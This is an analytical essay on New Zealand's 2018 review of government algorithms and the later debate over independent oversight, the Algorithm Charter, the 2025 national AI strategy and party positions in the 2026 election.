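The report makes ten recommendations in five groups:

1. **Human oversight.** Agencies could develop formal policies on the balance between automated and human decisions.
2. **Development and procurement.** They could seek the views of the people affected, build in checks on privacy, ethics and human rights, and embed te ao Māori through a Treaty-based partnership.
3. **Information and transparency.** They could explain in plain language how algorithms inform significant decisions, publish more technical detail, including computer code, and share good examples.
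4. **Review and safeguards.** They could regularly check whether algorithms that inform significant decisions work as intended or cause harm.
5. **Sharing best practice.** The government could set up a centre of excellence and make it easier for agencies to consult outside experts on privacy, ethics and data.

The Algorithm Assessment Report makes ten recommendations, five of which state only that "consideration should be given" to something. Four more refer to "scope", "opportunities", "merit" or what agencies "could" do. Only the recommendation to share good examples states plainly that something should happen. None has a deadline, and Stats NZ described them as options for ministers and agencies to consider.

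### The case for the review

The government could reasonably describe the review as a quick first overview. Within five months of the ministers' announcement, the public could read about tools that few people outside the agencies had known existed, and could compare the report with the agencies' own submissions.

Liz MacPherson, the Government Chief Data Steward, acknowledged "plenty of scope to lift our game" in a media release carried by Scoop as *Algorithms improve government policies and services* (2018). Researchers at the University of Otago (2018) called the review "an excellent initiative" and said some agencies had worked hard to balance the usefulness of their tools against privacy and the need to explain them.

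Officials also had good reasons to defend the use of algorithms. Customs processed almost 14 million travellers in a year and could not have examined each one closely. The Ministry of Education had cut the time it took to review a school bus route from weeks to hours. The government's most reassuring finding was that people, not computers, made almost all significant decisions. Officials put this near the top of their one-page *Summary of Findings*.

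### Decisions without a person

Stats NZ wrote that no agency had described a computer making a significant negative decision about a person without human oversight. Two pages later, it gave two examples that are hard to reconcile with that statement.

Inland Revenue could automatically take money from a person's wages or bank account to cover debts such as child support. It gave the person a chance to settle the debt first, and to discuss or challenge the deduction afterwards. The Courts Matters Bill, then before Parliament, would let computers order deductions for unpaid fines without a decision by a court official, though people could ask for a review.

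The bill was not yet law, so it does not contradict a claim about existing practice. Inland Revenue's deductions do contradict it, unless a warning and a later right of review count as human oversight. Stats NZ set a higher standard elsewhere in the report, saying that where algorithms matter to decisions with significant effects, people could reasonably expect a real person to have exercised judgement "over the final decision". Inland Revenue's published submission does not mention the deductions, so readers cannot check their details.

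The submissions suggest a third example. When a passenger checks in for a flight to New Zealand, Immigration New Zealand's system checks their visa and passport and replies to the airline in real time. The reply can be an instruction to refuse boarding or to contact the agency. The report describes the checks but not these instructions. The instruction to contact the agency suggests that an officer can step in, but the submission does not say how often that happens.

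Human involvement can also be limited. The Ministry of Justice wrote that a computer produces a daily list of people whose wages or benefits the ministry could take to pay fines, and an official decides whether to issue each order. The process results in about 40,000 orders a year, or roughly 160 each working day, and staff have to examine only a minimum percentage in depth. The ministry described this as "full human intervention and discretion". John Zerilli, a philosopher at Otago, responded to the report by repeating the university researchers' 2017 warning about relying too heavily on algorithms.

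### Where the summaries differ from the submissions

The report's most revealing omission is the immigration "harm model", one of the two disputes that preceded the review. The ministry described the pilot in its submission, but Stats NZ left it out of the report. The ministry wrote that staff had ranked risks in a spreadsheet "in a testing phase", but did not mention that the agency had confirmed in April that the work led to deportations. The review's method would not have exposed that gap, because officials relied on agencies to describe their own problems.

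Police were more candid about a scorecard that estimates how likely someone is to become a victim again. They wrote that it was "not proven scientifically" but reflected officers' typical value judgements. The appendix mentions officers' judgements but omits the statement that the scorecard was not scientifically proven.

The report also changed the meaning of a statistic. It credits better algorithms at Customs with a 245 percent increase in illicit drugs "seized by mail". Stats NZ's collection of submissions gives the same figure for seizures of methamphetamine and two related drugs, without linking it to the mail. Just before that figure, Customs wrote that algorithms played a very significant role in managing risk everywhere "except the mail stream". The figure is also a before-and-after comparison, so the increase may partly reflect more smuggling.

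### Did the report play down the risks?

In the technology magazine CIO, Frith Tweedie, a digital law specialist at the consultancy EY, called the report largely comprehensive but warned that its "perky approach" risked playing down problems of ethics, privacy and bias. The recommendations lacked detail, and none covered how agencies should deal with poor data or with suppliers who keep their methods secret. Tweedie also suspected that the police's family violence tools used ethnicity. The report and the police submission do not list ethnicity among the factors, but they do not rule it out either.

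The report's wording gives the main criticism some support. Stats NZ wrote in the body that the algorithms belonged to policies "intended to deliver some level of public benefit", but in the executive summary it wrote that the policies "deliver clear public benefit". The one-page summary leaves out the finding that few agencies regularly reviewed their tools.

The Otago researchers focused on what the report left out. It contained almost nothing about how accurate the algorithms were, what kinds of errors they made or whether those errors differed between groups. Readers could not tell whether a tool left the average person better off but a few people much worse off. James Maclaurin, one of the project's leaders, said a list was very different from an audit. The researchers also pointed out that people who want to appeal need to know why a system produced a particular result in their case,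 which a general explanation of how it works does not cover.

The review's most serious weakness as evidence is its lack of error rates. Ministers had announced the review as a way to ensure "transparency and fairness", as Scoop reported in *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (2018). It made government algorithms more transparent, but without them it could not show whether the algorithms were fair.

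Stats NZ acknowledged many of the review's limits, describing the information as self-reported and the scope as "necessarily limited". Open Government Partnership New Zealand called the findings "initial". Officials did not question the district health boards or most Crown entities, the public bodies that operate at arm's length from ministers. The report does, however, include the tools that the boards use to rank patients for surgery. Colin Gavaghan, a law professor at Otago, asked whether the government should extend the work to hospitals and schools and encourage companies to disclose their algorithms too. *When machines make decisions, be concerned* (O’Neill, 2018), published in the *National Business Review*, argued that the report should lead to more formal and rigorous oversight. Officials suggested that a further phase could cover more of government and examine existing algorithms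 in more detail, but said it would need more money and staff and left the decision to the government.

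## The dispute over independent oversight and a national strategy

Officials had left it to ministers to decide whether anyone should examine government algorithms in more detail. Before the review began, researchers at the University of Otago had proposed a public body to check these algorithms. That proposal and the AI Forum's call for a national strategy were still in dispute in late 2026.

### The Otago proposal

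The Otago group made its proposal on 19 April 2018, ten days after the Immigration Minister put the harm model on hold, according to Scoop's *Now is the time to consider a regulatory body* (2018). Knott, Maclaurin and Zerilli wrote in *Where did it algo wrong?* that it was unclear whether anyone knew how many predictive tools the government was using. They wanted an agency to publish a complete list of the tools, with each one's inputs, outputs and method. The agency would also report how often each tool's predictions were correct, whether it was biased against particular groups, whether it could produce explanations of its results, and how staff learned to use it.

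The researchers started with government because it was easier to regulate. Rules for companies such as Facebook would need long international negotiations, but New Zealand could change its own agencies' practice at once.

The oversight body proposed in 2018 was not clearly independent. The proposal was to house it in Stats NZ or in a project at Internal Affairs, the two organisations that soon ran the government's own review. It would also have advised agencies on buying and building tools, so it might have had to judge tools it had helped choose. Curran had not responded when the Otago Daily Times published *Call for Govt data-mining watchdog*, though Internal Affairs said discussions were under way.

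The group published its fuller report, *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019), in May 2019 with money from the New Zealand Law Foundation, which was contributing up to $432,217 to the project. The report now called for an independent regulator that would write guidelines, keep a register of government algorithms, report to the public each year and monitor the tools' effects. Agencies would work with the regulator before introducing a predictive algorithm or using an existing one for a new purpose. Computerworld pointed out that the group considered several models without settling on a detailed design. The group also left open whether the regulator should have legal powers.

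### Advice instead of a regulator

Officials preferred principles, shared practice and expert advice. In 2018 Stats NZ suggested forming a group of independent experts that agencies could consult. The Data Ethics Advisory Group followed, and Stats NZ lists it among the responses to the 2018 review. Under the original suggestion, agencies would decide when to consult the experts, who might therefore never examine a tool if the agency responsible for it saw no problem.

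The AI Forum of New Zealand also relied on voluntary work. It had promised new workstreams to carry out its recommendations, and in June 2018 it announced six working groups. Such groups could write guidance but had no authority over government agencies.

There were practical reasons to prefer advice. Agencies know what their tools are for and hold the data needed to test them, and a panel of experts costs less than a regulator. Gavaghan and colleagues acknowledged that very few countries had a comparable regulator and that those regulators were just starting, so nobody could yet show that a regulator worked better than advice.

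### Can agencies find their own errors?

*The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, by Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues, describes an American case that illustrates why the Otago group doubted that agencies could oversee their own algorithms. The juvenile courts in Washington DC had used a risk tool since 2004, and nobody challenged it until 2018. Defence lawyers then found only two studies of whether it worked, one of them 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis. Neither showed that the tool was valid, though everyone had assumed that someone had tested it properly.

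One foreign case cannot show how common such failures are in New Zealand, but the government's 2018 review could not have detected a similar failure because officials did not ask agencies for error rates.

Courts and complaints processes provide another check on government decisions. The Official Information Act entitles people to the reasons for a decision about them, and in 2003 the High Court held that reasons must allow a reviewing body to follow the thinking. People can also seek judicial review, complain of discrimination under the Human Rights Act, or ask an agency to correct personal information. Liddicoat and colleagues therefore saw no need to assume that algorithms required a new law.

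These rights apply to one case at a time. Suppose a tool wrongly rates 10 percent of one group as high risk and 20 percent of another. A person in the second group might prove that their own rating was wrong, but would need hundreds of other people's records to discover that the error rates differed. Gavaghan and colleagues argued more generally that individuals often lack the knowledge and money to challenge a tool and cannot see its effects across the population. This is their best argument for a regulator, and it holds even if every agency acts in good faith.

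### Is a human decision-maker a safeguard?

Officials treated human judgement as a main protection. Gavaghan and colleagues warned that it could become a "regulatory placebo", which reassures the public without improving decisions. Adding a person can make an accurate system less accurate. They thought human review was useful where a tool is too unreliable to work alone, where a decision depends on facts that a computer cannot easily weigh, or where the law should leave room for discretion. A right to human review would also require a right to know that a computer was involved, because people would not otherwise know to ask for a review.

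When Parliament gives officials a power, they generally cannot hand it to someone or something else, so an official who always follows a score may be acting unlawfully. But Liddicoat and colleagues noted that an official who disregards a favourable prediction could also face a legal challenge.

Counting how often staff overrule a tool would help show whether they still check its recommendations, but it would not be enough. If they accept 990 of 1,000 recommendations, the tool may be very good or they may have stopped checking. Finding out which would require testing the tool's accuracy, and the Otago group wanted its proposed agency to publish that information.

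The official commitment to human decisions has since weakened in at least one ministry. The government changed the law to allow automated decision-making at the Ministry of Social Development, according to the opposition Labour Party's *AI in New Zealand's Interests*.

### The Algorithm Charter

Officials took longer than planned to follow up the 2018 review. They had promised to work with civil society groups on the next steps for checking algorithms across government, and to finish by the end of February 2019. The work was still under way in April, according to Open Government Partnership New Zealand's *Commitment 8 progress report*. It was still under way in December, when the same body reported that officials had consulted the public on a draft Algorithm Charter.

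The government released the charter in July 2020. Agencies that sign it commit to explaining how algorithms inform decisions, working with Māori as Treaty partners, engaging with the people affected, managing bias, reviewing privacy and human rights, and keeping human oversight. Signing is voluntary, and the charter covers only the public sector.

By July 2022, 28 agencies had signed, according to a briefing released by Stats NZ (2022). They included ACC, Police, Corrections and the ministry that runs Immigration New Zealand. If the Social Wellbeing Agency counts as the successor to the Social Investment Agency, Customs was the only one of the 14 agencies in the 2018 review that had not signed, and it was not obliged to.

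The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the charter's first year and found that it had changed what agencies did. Some had set up ethics committees, listed their algorithms or questioned suppliers more closely. Taylor Fry concluded that agencies would not have moved towards publishing their algorithms online without the charter. This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can have an effect, though Taylor Fry based its findings on interviews and other consultation with agencies and experts and did not test the tools. It had also worked for Police, one of the signatories.

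The consultants also found serious gaps. Agencies were unsure what counted as an algorithm, many did not know how to put the Treaty commitment into practice, and some lacked the expertise to measure bias. Public information about the tools was fragmented and incomplete, and the charter's "light regulatory nature" limited how much it could reassure people. Taylor Fry, which had reviewed one year of the voluntary approach for the government, recommended an oversight body, a register updated every year and non-binding audits. The Otago group had already proposed much of this.

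Stats NZ supported the findings and said it was planning its response. But when a member of the public asked for an action plan that August, it replied that none existed or that it could not find one. Stats NZ had also intended to publish a separate assessment of its own compliance in early 2022, but a COVID-19 lockdown and other priorities interrupted the work, which had only recently resumed by September 2022. The draft questions covered whether staff had identified bias and commissioned peer reviews, but not how often an algorithm was wrong.

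The charter was still in use in July 2025, when the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment described itself as a signatory, but this does not show that agencies were complying with it. In October 2026 the Greens were still campaigning for public registers of the AI systems that agencies use.

### What became of Curran's action plan

The second dispute began on 2 May 2018, when Curran launched the AI Forum's report and promised that the government would act. In *Government will move quickly on AI action plan*, Curran (2018) said New Zealand urgently needed an action plan and an ethical framework for AI, but she gave no deadline or budget. As a first step, she would formalise the government's relationship with Otago's centre for law and policy in emerging technologies. She did not mention the oversight agency that Otago researchers had proposed two weeks earlier.

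Curran met the Forum in July to discuss its recommendations, but left the portfolio later that year. The government published no national AI strategy for another seven years. Shane Reti, the minister responsible for science and technology, wrote in MBIE's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that New Zealand had until then been the only OECD country without one. It is unclear how far Curran's departure explains the delay.

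The Algorithm Charter partly provided the ethical framework by setting ethical commitments for government agencies. But officials developed it in response to the algorithm review, and it did not cover the businesses and members of the public that Curran had also wanted to reach.

### The Forum's second attempt

By September 2019 the AI Forum of New Zealand had published its own roadmap, *Towards Our Intelligent Future* (2019). One section was headed "New Zealand Shouldn't Wait for a National AI Strategy", and the chapter on recent developments included the heading "Inactivity in the Last 12 Months".

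The roadmap compared 18 AI strategies across eight areas of public policy. It tied AI to national goals, including fewer deaths from breast cancer and road accidents, and better control of wilding conifers, the self-sown pines that spread across open country. The Forum brought in people who had been critical in 2018. Matt Boyd of Adapt Research, who had attacked the Forum's jobs chapter on his blog, contributed to the roadmap, and Frith Tweedie, who had faulted the government's algorithm review, worked on the legal material. The Forum also added an introduction to AI in a Māori context.

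This was a more practical case than the $54 billion estimate because readers could later check whether deaths had fallen. But it also made a national strategy look less essential. If hospitals and transport agencies could pursue such goals without one, a strategy would be useful mainly for coordinating their work.

### The case for existing law and wider digital policy

New Zealand has often left new technologies to general law and added rules when a problem appeared. As Liddicoat and colleagues observed, its statutes still did not define the internet in 2019. According to the law firm Dentons, the Privacy Commissioner agreed in 2024 that AI did not yet need its own law, though he wanted quick progress. At the time, ministers were preparing a programme of AI work across several portfolios.

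This is an argument against an AI law more than against a strategy. A government can coordinate research, training and its own purchases without passing new rules, and in 2018 the Forum wanted a strategy but warned against early legislation.

AI adoption in the years without a strategy provides some evidence about whether New Zealand needed one. In surveys that MBIE cites, the share of larger New Zealand businesses using AI rose from 48 percent in 2023 to 67 percent in 2024, so big firms did not need a government plan to adopt it. Small and medium-sized firms were slower, with 68 percent having no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, whereas 38 percent of such firms in Australia were not planning to adopt it. The gap gives some support to the Forum's worry about falling behind, but the surveys used different questions and cannot show that a strategy would have closed it.

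MBIE also cites research finding that countries with clear AI strategies outperform those with fragmented or restrictive policies. That may be because countries already ahead in technology were more likely to write a strategy.

### The 2025 strategy

The government published its strategy in July 2025 to encourage businesses to use AI. MBIE argued that New Zealand could not compete with companies such as Google and OpenAI because building a large general-purpose model often costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It wanted the country to become good at adapting other people's models, especially in fields such as farming and health care. In the foreword, Reti cites a possible gain of $76 billion by 2038. The figure comes from Microsoft, which sells AI and helped pay for the Forum's 2018 report.

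Knott notes in *NZ's AI Strategy* that, to build skills, the government relied partly on existing university courses and higher subsidies for some subjects. The table compares the government's approach with the Forum's six themes.

| Theme | AI Forum, 2018 | Government, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | One plan for research, business and government agencies | A plan for business, with a different minister leading on AI in agencies |
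| Awareness | Public discussion and research on AI's effects | Help for firms that do not see what AI could do for them |
| Adoption | How-to guides and support for small firms and exporters | The main aim, with a guide to responsible use |
| Data | More public data, and agreements for sharing data safely | Guidance for firms on privacy and security |
| Talent | More courses, recruitment abroad and AI in schools | Existing courses and higher subsidies for some subjects |
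| Law, ethics and society | An ethics group, preparation for job changes and reviews of several laws | Existing law, updated when needed, and the OECD's AI principles |

The two plans are most alike on adoption and differ most on coordination, which had been the Forum's best argument for having a strategy. MBIE worked with the Forum on a map of the country's AI organisations, but that does not show that the 2018 recommendations shaped the strategy. Reti presented the strategy as part of the government's economic programme, *Going for Growth*.

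MBIE called its approach to regulation "light-touch and principles-based". Privacy, consumer and human rights law already applied to AI, and the government would amend it to enable innovation or deal with new risks. MBIE reasoned that firms hold back when they do not know what rules are coming.

Labour argued that this approach relied too heavily on existing law and on decisions by overseas technology companies. It also complained that responsibility for AI was split between ministers and agencies, a problem the Forum had identified in 2018. Dentons had criticised the government's 2024 plans for leaving individual agencies to consult Māori without national coordination. In 2026 the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI* reported a call for human rights and the Treaty to guide policy. The strategy praises Te Hiku Media, whose software transcribes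 the Māori language with 92 percent accuracy, but promoting a Māori organisation's product does not give Māori a say in the rules.

### The 2026 election

Both disputes became election issues in 2026. National, the largest party in government, defended the strategy as proportionate to the risks and opposed a separate AI office or safety agency, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). David Seymour, the leader of its coalition partner ACT, wanted someone in government to monitor overseas developments.

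Labour promised an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to coordinate policy, set standards and guide government purchasing. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reported that the office would use existing resources, but that the party's technology spokesperson could not put a cost on the wider plan. The regulator in the headline was for online safety, and Labour did not propose an independent body to test government algorithms. It promised that a person would remain accountable when a government decision affected someone's access to a service, which is a weaker guarantee than promising that a person would make the decision.

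The Greens came closest to the Otago proposal. They promised public registers, audits of high-risk algorithms, a right to challenge decisions made with AI, and an AI office that would grow into an independent commission. They also ruled out fully automated decisions in public services that could substantively affect people's lives. The similarity does not show that they took the ideas from Otago.

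The election on 7 November produced no clear winner. MacManus (2026) explained in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* that National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58. The centrist Opportunity Party won the other seven, so the governing parties needed its support, while the left could not form a government even with it.

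Christopher Luxon, the National leader and caretaker prime minister, met Opportunity's leader on 29 November. Opportunity's negotiators included its chief of staff, Iain Lees-Galloway, who as Immigration Minister had put the harm model on hold in 2018. Oliver (2026) wrote in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* that a new government was unlikely before the new year. Labour's Office of AI and the Greens' commission were unlikely to become government policy soon, and the 2025 strategy remained in place while the talks continued.
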